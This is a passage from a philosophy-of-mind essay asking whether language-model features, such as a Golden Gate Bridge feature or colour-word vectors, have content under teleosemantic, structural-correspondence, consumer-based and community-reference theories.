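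This depends on saying that training preserved the response for the sake of truth rather than approval. One reason to say so is that developers ask raters to check facts because they want the model to be right about the world. On that view, a model that repeats its raters' misconception wins approval but fails to do what it was supposed to do. But the developers' aim is about the world, so it already has content. If their aim determines that the response was preserved for truth rather than approval, the feature's content derives partly from the content of that aim and is not original. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts a similar conclusion for the names a model produces. It denies that a model's uses of names connect to the chains of communication that link human speakers, and it appeals to design intentions to explain a derivative kind of reference.

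If we leave out the developers' aims, whether the feature has a function directed at the world depends on how selection actually worked. When raters look things up or have independent sources, their approval depends on the facts, so the facts are a good explanation of why some answers did better than others. If the raters all rely on the same rumour, the rumour is a better explanation. The feature might therefore have functions directed at the world on some topics and not on others. The bridge would be one of the more favourable topics, since many people have seen it.

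Some training doesn't depend on what raters, or anyone else, believe about a particular answer. A program can check whether a model's code passes its tests, or whether a proof is valid, and reward the model accordingly. But whether a proof is valid depends only on the proof and the rules, so proofs resemble Othello. Code is a little different because a real computer has to run it, though the code's text and input normally determine the result.

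*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* ends by arguing that a system can have world-relevant competence, at least in the case of understanding, without representations directed at the world. If so, a model's good answers to questions about bridges would not be evidence that its features are about bridges, because it could answer very well whatever its features represented.

### Borrowed selection and indirect contact

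The most detailed reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière is Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023). Cojocariu accepts that training is a real process of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its success depends on the same world that its states are about. A language model has to produce text that suits its context or pleases its raters. The raters have dealt with the world, but the model only has to satisfy them, so he says its selection history is connected to the world indirectly, through them.

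The borrowed standard does not seem to be the main obstacle. One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objected that people also judge the success of PID controllers, devices that engineers tune to hold something like a temperature steady. But a controller with a thermometer does respond to temperature, even though an engineer decided which temperature was right and the controller has no stake in it. Likewise, if a breeder selects dogs for pointing at birds, the dogs' visual states can come to have the function of responding to birds, even though it is the breeder who wants the birds. A text-trained model is unusual because, unlike the controller and the dogs, it has no access to the thing itself.

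Cojocariu says that teleosemantics was designed for what he calls causal coupling. If you take away the fly, the frog's cells stop firing, because the fly controls them. Fires are only among the remote causes of a language model's states, through the people who wrote about them, and he calls this relation causal ancestry. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon change how they use "outside", because outside is now a deadly vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting stepping outside for some fresh air. It will improve only when the settlers' writing enters a new training corpus.

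This conflates the weights with the activations. The model's general associations with "outside" are in the weights, which do stay fixed. But if a settler writes in the prompt that the air outside is unbreathable, the activations change immediately. If a newspaper reports that the bridge has closed and someone gives the report to a model, the closure is one cause of the model's current state, perhaps a day later. Delay alone does not prevent detection, since people see stars by light emitted centuries ago. So coupling through text is possible in principle, though it lasts only as long as people keep sending reports.

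The bridge feature is a poor example of such coupling, because it is active on any passage about the bridge, whether the bridge is open or closed. A feature for closures would be a better example, but it would still need a history in which its response to closure reports was useful because bridges had closed. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that newer robot models have histories in which success depends on what happens in the world, because their training rewards actions that achieve a physical goal. Attaching a finished language model to a robot does not give the model such a history.

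Cojocariu also compares a language model to a map drawn from other maps. But a map of Paris copied from an older map is still a map of Paris, and it is wrong if it leaves out a street. If the comparison holds, it supports the weaker claim that a model's content is inherited, not that the model has none. Neander's theory, though, was meant for states more like a surveyor's observations than like copied maps. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether reference requires the human kind of involvement with the world, or whether that is just one way to achieve it. The map example suggests that there is more than one way, but CT describes only one.

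### False, fictional and future-directed text

If the layers below the feature respond to the bridge by responding to text, fictional text about the bridge should be something like an illusion, but pre-training does not treat it as one. A novel in which the Golden Gate Bridge collapses is as good a source of tokens to predict as an engineering report, and a model that expected novels to be true would predict them worse. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* says that a model works inside a "quoted environment" and can never check whether a sentence is true. During pre-training, at least, being able to check would benefit the model only where it helped predict what people write.

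The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* illustrates this with Santa Claus. A model presumably has states that correlate closely with talk of Santa, and researchers could probably make it bring up Santa as persistently as Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. If the model says that Santa exists, people can call this an error. But if it was trained only to predict tokens, that sentence may be the correct prediction in context, in which case the model has made no error by its own standard.

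A Santa feature also raises a problem about explanation. Pre-training would produce it for the same reason as the bridge feature, because certain words tend to occur together and the feature helps to predict them. Santa does not exist, so he cannot be part of that explanation. If the same kind of explanation is complete for the bridge feature, the bridge is not part of it either, and CT would imply that the feature represents only the wording.

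Passages about the bridge agree with one another because the bridge exists, whereas passages about Santa agree because of a tradition. One could answer, then, that the explanations are the same only up to a point. Similarly, a toad's eye responds to a pattern of light, but there is a further explanation of why that pattern was worth responding to. The comparison with the toad fails at selection, because a toad that snapped at a convincing picture of a worm got nothing to eat. Pre-training rewards a model equally for predicting passages about real and invented things, so once the text is given, the bridge's existence makes no difference to the reward.

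Millikan can explain false reports more easily. On her view, we perceive through language when conditions are normal, which roughly means the conditions under which the process historically served its function. A hearer who believes a lie is in much the same position as someone who sees a mirage. This explanation works for human hearers because they often benefit from true reports and rarely from false ones. In pre-training, however, normal conditions would just be those in which the text is typical of the corpus, and typical text includes typical lies.

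Text about the future causes a different problem because it can be sincere and correct. Newspapers discussed the plan for the Golden Gate Bridge for years before construction began in 1933. An article from the 1920s would probably activate the bridge feature strongly, since it uses the name and mentions San Francisco, the strait and the tolls, but the bridge cannot have caused that article. On CT, the activation would be an error if the feature's content were that the bridge is there, even though every reader would say the article was about the bridge. A mention of next year's repairs is less of a problem because the bridge helped cause the mention, even if the repairs did not.

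A feature with the content "bridge wording is here" would be correct for the novel, the lie and the article from the 1920s, which fits what pre-training rewarded.

Post-training does introduce some of the missing distinctions. Raters would normally mark a model down for telling an adult that Santa exists, or for reporting the collapse in the novel as news. They would also reward it for saying that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, because that is true in the stories. So a model may learn to treat the bridge and Holmes differently in its answers. But the later layers could produce these answers using a bridge feature that still responded only to wording, if other states indicated whether the passage was fact or fiction. The change in the model's answers would then be no reason to think that post-training had changed what the bridge feature has the function of responding to.

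## Does mirroring the structure of colour or space give features sensory content?

Pre-training does not seem to favour responding to the bridge over responding to bridge wording, so CT gives little reason to count the bridge as the feature's content. But CDAT concerns whole families of states whose similarities mirror similarities among things, and text-trained models have such families. Their vectors for "red", "orange" and "yellow" are arranged somewhat as the colours are, and their vectors for cities form a rough map. So a feature for orange might represent a colour even though the model has never received any light.

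### Colour words and colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran an early test in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*. They took the 18 most common colour names from a dataset in which 51 people had named 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They then took vectors for each name from BERT and two similar text-only models, averaging over 366 simple sentences such as "the skirt is red".

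One comparison ranked pairs of colour names by similarity, first using the models' vectors and then using the colours themselves. The rank correlation was 0.24 in BERT's best layer, which means the two rankings agreed on which of two pairs was more similar roughly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, did about as well (0.23), and simple counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17. The agreement came from broad clusters. Violet was close to purple and pink and far from olive in both rankings, but the order within a cluster did not match consistently.

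Their other comparison looks more impressive. A linear map from the vectors to the chips' positions in CIELAB explained about 75 percentage points more of the variance than the same procedure did after the researchers had shuffled the chips' colours. But the input for chip $c$ was an average of the name vectors $e_t$,

$$x_c = \sum_t p_{ct}\, e_t$$

where $p_{ct}$ is the share of people who called the chip $t$. If half of them called it "blue" and half "green", the input is already halfway between the two names. Even arbitrary vectors could do fairly well here, provided they were linearly independent, because the map could assign each name its typical colour and mix the colours in the same proportions. Shuffling the chips would not reveal this. Word counts scored nearly as high as BERT, so the modest rank correlations are probably the better guide to what the models learned from text.

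### Months, maps and word counts

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark extended the question to places and dates. They found that a linear probe could read the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical events from a language model's activations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain such findings by how often words occur near each other.

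Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn vectors whose products approximate

$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that $M_{ij}$ depends mainly on how far apart two months are, so that January and February have about the same value as June and July. They prove that if this holds exactly, the largest varying components of the vector for month $i$ are

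$$\left(a\cos\tfrac{\pi i}{6},\; a\sin\tfrac{\pi i}{6}\right)$$

and the twelve months lie on a circle. Similar reasoning gives an open curve for historical years. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states predicts the main directions of variation quite well, both in word embeddings and in a large language model.

The researchers then removed all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The months, excluding "May" because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary. The researchers think this happened because many words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so the months' co-occurrences with other words are enough to recover their order. A handful of strongly seasonal words could restore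 the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not.

People write "ski" near "December" because skiing needs snow, so the seasons help to explain the circle, which is more than an accident of grammar. Even so, the method needs only word counts.

The same approach works for music. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports that the chord statistics of Bach's chorales stay roughly the same if one shifts every chord by the same interval or inverts the intervals. According to the paper, this symmetry accounts for about 82 per cent of the structure in how chords occur together and produces a matching geometry in the model ChordBERT. A listener might also hear relations among the chords, but ChordBERT has only received chord symbols.

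Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the idea to taxonomies, which are not a sensory domain. They assume that words close together in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", tend to occur together more often than distant ones, and derive that the main directions among the vectors should separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For organisms, one direction splits plants from animals, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, and across many hierarchies the match was much better than with shuffled labels.

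This makes it harder to treat a mirrored structure as a sign of sensory content, because training on text seems to reproduce whatever structure governs how people use words, whether they know that structure from sight, calendars or biology.

### Where the match is weakest

Colour has a rich vocabulary, so it may make text look more informative about the senses than it usually is. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words, using the instructions that people had received in two large rating studies. Seven of the scales, such as how arousing a word is, did not directly concern the senses or movement. Six concerned senses, including how far people experience something by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body.

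Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model agreed with a person as well as two people agreed with each other. For 16 of the 28 combinations of model and general scale, they found no credible evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these involved GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, and none involved the two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

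Gemini was also trained on images and had none either, so images cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people's ratings link most closely to vision, and the strength of this link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in its improvement. The figure for Gemini compared with PaLM was 26 per cent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images, because the companies disclose little about how they trained the models.

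They also suggest that motor ratings are the worst because people seldom describe movements in detail. If so, a text-trained model reproduces a sensed or felt domain only as well as writers have described it. But the study measured answers, not activations, so a model might contain structure that it fails to use when asked for a rating. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance on sensorimotor scales. The training may have brought out structure the model already had, or the model may have learned from the ratings how people answer such questions.

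### Convergence between models

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. A defender of sensory content could argue that if a vision model and a language model arrive at the same structure, they represent the same things.

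In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Some measures give higher scores to models whose vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which can raise the scores of deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which image went with which text and recalculating the score. They counted only the part of the original score that exceeded what shuffling normally produced.

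They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pairs of images and texts. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. A second measure was the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common, which would be only about $10/1023$, or 1 per cent, for unrelated models. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. So more capable models agree more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis posits.

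Agreement about neighbours might be enough for CDAT, since Neander allows analogs to distort distances. But this agreement is weak evidence about what a state represents. Two photographs of dogs are close together in a vision model because they look alike, and their captions may be close together in a language model because people describe such photographs in similar words. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for fixing content, so anyone relying on it risks mistaking a correlation for a representation.

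Prompts can also increase the similarity. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found that telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear" moved its representations closer to those of vision or audio encoders. They say the model predicts text as if it had visual or auditory evidence "that is never actually supplied". The result helps show how much sensory structure text contains, but it counts against calling the states perceptions on Neander's theory, because they changed in response to a word in the prompt, with nothing to see or hear.

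### What drives the analogs?

CDAT requires a system to have the function of producing its states as analogs, and to produce them in response to the things they mirror. The first condition is easier for a text-trained model to meet. Nava and Wyart say that the geometry they found "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", meaning that one can explain the geometry without asking what it lets the model do. This doesn't rule out a selected-effects function, because training adjusts word2vec's vectors to fit the co-occurrences. If training gives functions, the vectors plausibly have the function of mirroring co-occurrence, and mirroring a taxonomy might then be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart.

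A large language model may do better. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that such models use circular structure to do arithmetic on repeating quantities, which could help them answer questions like which month comes five months after November. If training preserved the circle because it helped the model answer correctly, mirroring the order of the months could be one of the circle's functions.

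The second condition is the real obstacle, because token numbers, unlike light, carry no similarities for the model's states to preserve. Suppose someone describes a jumper to the model. If the jumper's colour had been slightly different, she would have used either the same word, leaving the model's input unchanged, or a different one. The jumper can still help cause the model's state, but the similarity between the vectors for "red" and "orange" was in the weights before she described it. That similarity came from training text written by people who can see.

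Abdou and colleagues found some evidence that the vectors follow patterns of word use where these differ from the similarities between colours. Colour names that tend to occur with particular other words matched CIELAB less well, while names that occur more often as adjectives matched it better. Phrases like "red tape" affect what a model learns about "red" but have nothing to do with how red looks.

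CIELAB measures how different two colours look to people, and Neander accepts that human colour states do not mirror the similarities among the surface properties they represent. So to the extent that a model's vectors match CIELAB, they mirror human colour perception, not surfaces. If this mismatch prevents CDAT from assigning human colour states their contents, CDAT can hardly assign surface colours as the contents of vectors that copy the same pattern.

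The circle of months shows why structure needs the second condition. If the similarity of two months depends only on the interval between them, moving every month one place round the circle, or reversing their order, changes none of the similarities. Twenty-four ways of matching the twelve points to the twelve months fit equally well, so nothing in the circle makes one point January. Relations to words like "ski" can break the tie, but that leaves open what makes the vector for "ski" about skiing. CDAT would break the tie by appeal to what the system produces each state in response to, and a language model produces the January state in response to the word "January".

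The distality principle might help if the model mirrored colours by mirroring how writers use colour words. Training would then have to favour mirroring that use because it matched the colours. Suppose the writers of a corpus all have trouble telling red from green, and so often use the two words for the same things. Pre-training would bring the vectors for "red" and "green" closer together, which would improve the model's predictions of that corpus. By contrast, a visual system that merged the two colours would be worse at finding ripe fruit. As with the bridge, pre-training alone seems to reward agreement with writers whether or not they are right.

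Karkada and colleagues say that models which arrange hues in a wheel "develop a form of perceptual grounding". This seems right if it means that the models have learned some facts about how colours look. Xu and colleagues mention studies in which people born with little or no sight had much the same colour concepts as sighted people. Someone blind from birth can know that orange is more like red than like blue, but this knowledge about colours is not a visual state. Spatial maps are an even weaker case for sensory content, since sighted people who know that Oslo is north of Rome do not normally perceive it either.

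*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests that if grounded and ungrounded representations do not measurably differ, there is little reason to say that grounding matters to whether a model explains human behaviour. That may be a sensible rule for choosing models in psychology. But on CDAT, two systems with exactly the same geometry could have different contents if one had the function of responding to colours and the other had the function of responding to words.

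### A shade that no text names

For a text-trained model, the counterpart of Hume's missing shade of blue is a shade that people can see but that no text distinguishes from its neighbours. Lacking an ordinary name is not enough, because web designers write colours as six-character codes, which can name about 16.8 million shades.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a result that bears on this. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $C$ the preceding text, $Y$ the next token and $X$ a code that may treat several states of the world as the same. The lowest loss that a predictor using this code can achieve is

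$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, X)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even if one knows the state of the world. The second is the extra loss from merging states, which is zero exactly when the merged states give the same next-token probabilities in essentially every context that occurs in training. The simplest code with no extra loss keeps only the distinctions that affect the text.

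If writers use exactly the same words for two shades of blue-green, merging them does not increase a model's prediction error, so training does not push the model to keep them apart. Dalla Riva notes that a creature with other senses may distinguish states that cannot be distinguished through text. A person, for example, could tell the two shades apart by looking at them.

Differences that barely affect the text are also at risk. Suppose that two shades are equally common, and that writers choose "teal" over "turquoise" 60 per cent of the time for one and 50 per cent for the other. Merging them costs

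$$H(0.55) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.6) + H(0.5)\right] \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}$$

each time the choice comes up, which is seldom. Dalla Riva predicts that a pressure towards simplicity will remove low-value distinctions like this first.

The theorem describes an ideal code rather than the one training finds. It also assumes that the state of the world is available to encode, whereas a language model has only textual evidence of it. His experiments used very small models, with languages as the states of the world and texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Extending the result to colours is therefore speculative, but the limitation to textual evidence further weakens the case for the unnamed shade.

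In Hume's example, the shade puts the viewer into a new state, and the interpolation problem is about what that state represents. In a text-trained model, the shade never produces a new state. There are points between the vectors for "teal" and "turquoise", but a point that no input produces is only a possible state. A researcher could put the model into that state by averaging the two vectors, but then the cause would be the researcher's arithmetic rather than the shade. If a user wrote "a shade halfway between teal and turquoise", the model might answer questions about it sensibly, but it would be responding to a description made of familiar words, which is how people form concepts of things they have never seen. A model that received pixels could go into a slightly different state in response to the shade itself, whether or not anyone had a word for it.

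## Which theories of content are left for features that are not sensory?

If the bridge feature is not a sensory-perceptual representation, Neander's theory does not determine its content, but several other theories apply to states of any kind. Some still base content on function but drop the restriction to perception. Others base it on the community whose words a model reproduces, the relations among the model's own states, or the best interpretation of its behaviour. These theories differ in what content they assign to the feature and in how easily the feature can be wrong.

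### Word embeddings and their consumers

Mallory has worked out a consumer-based account for a simple case, word2vec's word embeddings. On this kind of theory, which comes from Millikan, a state's content depends on what must be true for its users to succeed. In a talk on the project, Mallory described word2vec as the starting point because it has no attention heads or fine-tuning.

One version of word2vec receives a word $t$ and estimates how likely each other word $c$ is to appear near it. Every word has an embedding $v_t$ and a second vector $u_t$ for its appearances as a neighbour. The estimate is

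$$p(c \mid t) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_t)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w \cdot v_t)}$$

Suppose that "toll" appears near "bridge" in a passage. Training then moves the embedding of "bridge" by a small amount, which depends on the step size $\eta$:

$$v_t \leftarrow v_t + \eta\Big(u_c - \sum_w p(w \mid t)\,u_w\Big)$$

The bracket contains the vector of the neighbour that actually appeared, minus the average vector of the neighbours the network expected. Over a whole corpus, these steps cancel out once the network's expectations for "bridge" match, on average, what people write near it. (In practice, word2vec usually replaces the sum with a cheaper approximation.)

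The consumer here is the step that turns an embedding into probabilities. It succeeds if "bridge" does appear near the words to which the step gives high probabilities. A consumer-based theory therefore suggests that the embedding describes the contexts in which the word appears, and this is what Mallory concludes. He adds that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what happens next. For example, a toad's state could mean both "there is food" and "snap". The directive half of an embedding would presumably be an instruction to expect certain neighbours. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* reports that Millikan regards pushmi-pullyu representations as the most primitive intentional mental representations, common to humans and other animals.

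Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The formula for $p(c \mid t)$ shows how this could reflect facts about contexts. Taking logarithms,

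$$(v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}})\cdot u_c = \log\frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{queen})} + k$$

where $k$ is the same for every neighbour $c$. The difference between the two embeddings records which neighbours are more common for one word than for the other, such as "he" rather than "she". If "man" and "woman" differ in the same way, the two differences are parallel, and one can explain the result without mentioning any actual king.

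The bridge feature is a contextual activation, so it would describe the current passage, not the general behaviour of a word. Its consumers are the later layers. In a model that has only been pre-trained, they succeed if the feature leads them to predict the right tokens. Its content would then be something like "words about the bridge are likely to come next", together with an instruction to make those words more probable. Neander's causal theory (CT) cannot give the feature this content, because the next token does not cause the feature to activate. A consumer-based theory does not require a feature to be caused by what it represents. If post-training also makes success depend on true answers, the feature's consumers may need facts about the bridge as well.

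One difficulty is that a feature's consumers, the network's later layers, have no needs independent of the features they use. A toad needs food whether or not its T5-2 cells are working, but training shapes the later layers and the features at the same time. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* objects that selection can fix content only in a system already organised to use it. This objection is weaker here because a finished network is organised that way. Even so, the later layers need only whatever lowers the error in training, and that may not determine whether a feature represents the bridge or writing about it.

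The pushmi-pullyu label also might not show that embeddings are especially primitive. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the core of teleosemantics, combined with Millikan's claim about simple representations, implies that all representations are pushmi-pullyu.

### Success at a task

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from a system's success at its tasks. A state gets its content from a relation to the world that the system exploits and that helps explain this success. The relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, which is a match between two sets of relations like the one CDAT uses.

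The place cells in a rat's brain are a standard example. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, and in some models of route-planning, the rat uses these links to find a short route while standing still. If these models are right, the rat reaches its goal partly because the links match the layout of the places, so the cells represent those places. This correspondence can give the cells content even when nothing in the environment is making them fire, whereas CDAT requires a system to produce each state in response to what it mirrors. This difference removes the obstacle that kept CDAT from applying to a model's colour vectors.

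In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams considers what accounts based on structural correspondence imply for language models. He warns that such correspondences are very easy to find. One might be able to pair a person's neurons with nearby objects so that slight differences in the neurons' colour match some relation among the objects, but the colours would represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to them. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids don't help explain why the frog catches flies. So for a correspondence to ground content, the system must be causally sensitive to the internal relation, and its success must depend on how well that relation matches the external one.

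As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues. They gave language models a prompt that stated the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation, and its leading answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other prompts. This often changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This is some evidence that the models use a relation between vectors, not just the individual vectors.

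Whether the match with geography explains success depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. On Shea's theory, the system's history determines which of these is its task. A task is an outcome that helped to stabilise the system's behaviour through natural selection, the system's own persistence, or learning from feedback. Training a network is learning from feedback, so the theory covers it without treating training as a kind of evolution.

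In pre-training, the outcome that stabilises behaviour is producing a probable next token. Williams allows that a model might achieve this by representing the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce errors. But it might instead rely on which city names people write near which country names.

He proposes a test to separate these possibilities. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the pattern of co-occurrence should differ from the pattern of actual capitals. Researchers could adjust the arrangement of a model's activations to match each pattern more closely in turn, and see which change improves its performance more. They should measure a pre-trained model's performance by how well it predicts text, and a chatbot's by how often its answers are true.

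An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 does part of this. They used a probe to find directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Shifting an activation away from a city's actual coordinates made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, while shifting it towards them helped slightly. However, Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so the truth of their answers was the wrong measure of success. The researchers also did not test how well the activations matched patterns of word use. The result therefore shows that disturbing these activations makes the models' answers worse, but not whether the activations represent places or how people write about them.

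A single feature cannot mirror a structure by itself, so the bridge feature could get its content from a structural correspondence only as part of a set. For example, the set might contain features for different landmarks, with the features being more similar when the landmarks are closer together. Later layers would also have to use those similarities, perhaps to work out which of two landmarks is closer to Alcatraz. Otherwise, the feature's content must come from a correlation. In a model with only pre-training, the feature's correlation with bridge wording seems to explain the model's success more directly than its correlation with anything about the bridge. In a chatbot whose post-training rewarded true answers, the bridge itself is a better candidate for the feature's content.

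In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod argues that it would be odd if post-training, a relatively marginal procedure, made the difference between having content and lacking it, when pre-training is what makes the models impressive. This argument has become weaker with time, since fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe. Even a brief stage of training could matter to content, since it could add little to a model's abilities and still preserve a certain feature because of what the feature indicated about the world.

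Grindrod's argument about pre-training is stronger. Suppose engineers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words stood for nothing. The model would plausibly still become very good at predicting the next word. Text about real bridges differs, because the bridges help to explain its patterns, but the example shows that success at prediction does not in general require that there be anything besides the text for the features to be about.

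The main problem for Shea's theory is that a chatbot has gone through both kinds of training. If its feature helps it both to predict text about the bridge and to give true answers about the bridge, the theory may assign the feature two contents. Williams's test would then have to show which content matters more for each task.

### The community's words

The words a model outputs already have meanings in a community. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this to argue that a model's words may refer to things in the world. They imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence, which falsely credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, who did prove it. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he belongs to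 a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

People also rely on experts. Many speakers cannot tell elms from beeches, but if one of them points to an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference depends on a word's history and on deference to other speakers, not on experience of the thing. The words in a language model's input have such histories too. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore take the central question to be whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They think its interactions with people count in favour of this, but they do not claim to settle the matter.

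One objection is that a speaker has to intend to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this cannot mean intending to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts their point about the history of words but doubts that intentions play no role. It argues that someone can intend to refer to a thing without knowing anything about its nature or how the word came to refer to it. Luke could have this less demanding kind of intention. It is much less clear whether a language model could, and the example of Luke doesn't help to decide that.

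Grindrod's approach is similar to Mandelkern and Linzen's. He applies two theories of linguistic meaning. He thinks theories of mental content are the wrong place to look, since people wonder about language models because of how they use language. One of the two theories is Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes producers from consumers. (Evans's consumers are people, not the mechanisms that Millikan calls consumers.) Producers of the name "Golden Gate Bridge" deal with the bridge itself, as its engineers and drivers do, and keep the name attached to it. Consumers pick up the name from others. On Evans's account, language models can use names meaningfully but cannot be producers.

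The other theory is Millikan's account of language, in which words have their own functions. People keep copying a word because using it has helped speakers and hearers coordinate, and its meaning depends on how it has helped them. The word's function comes from this history, so a speaker does not have to create it. Grindrod concludes that a language model's outputs can have meaning even if the model does not meet the conditions for mental content, because the outputs depend on an existing linguistic system.

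Both approaches are promising for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in a model's answer, but neither gives the bridge feature content, because the feature is not a word. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the meaning of words from the meaning of a speaker's internal states with the example of someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud. The person has beliefs and desires, but whether the sentences are meaningful when they say them is a further question. A language model might be in the reverse position, producing meaningful words without meaningful internal states.

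A feature is not about what a word refers to merely because it helps to produce the word. A nerve that moves a writer's fingers as she types "spider" is not about spiders. Directions in the J-space, which make a model ready to say particular words, seem the best candidates for getting content from the words they help to produce. The direction for "spider" has a better claim than the nerve to be about spiders, because the model uses it to work out how many legs a spider has without producing the word. But that reason depends on how the model uses the direction, not on what the word means to people.

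In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon warn more generally against applying assumptions about public representations, such as words and maps, to states inside brains or AI systems. Speakers can correct one another's use of a public word. If the bridge feature is active on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge, nothing inside the model corresponds to another speaker who objects.

### Inferential and distributional role

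A feature might instead get its content from its relations to other states. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. One is relational grounding, in which inferential or distributional relations link a representation to other linguistic representations. They think that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to things in the world, matters for their problem, and Cojocariu agrees. Someone who holds that a representation's role determines its content would say that relational grounding is enough for content.

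"Role" can mean inferential role or distributional role. The inferential role of "bridge" includes what follows from calling something a bridge, such as that it crosses something. Its distributional role is the pattern of contexts in which the word appears. The two overlap but can differ sharply. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, yet calling the soup hot rules out calling it cold. "Fog" often appears near "Golden Gate Bridge", but the bridge's presence doesn't imply fog.

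Grindrod answers the objection that text reveals only distributions, not meanings, by pointing out that statistical methods often find hidden variables that explain the patterns in their data. Some of these variables could be properties of meaning. The vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in much the same way as those for "man" and "woman", which suggests that word vectors capture something like gender, although nobody labelled the words. Using probes, researchers have also found information in BERT's activations about parts of speech, sentence structure and which phrases refer to the same thing. So learning from distributions doesn't limit a model to recording distributions, and some of what it learns may support inferences.

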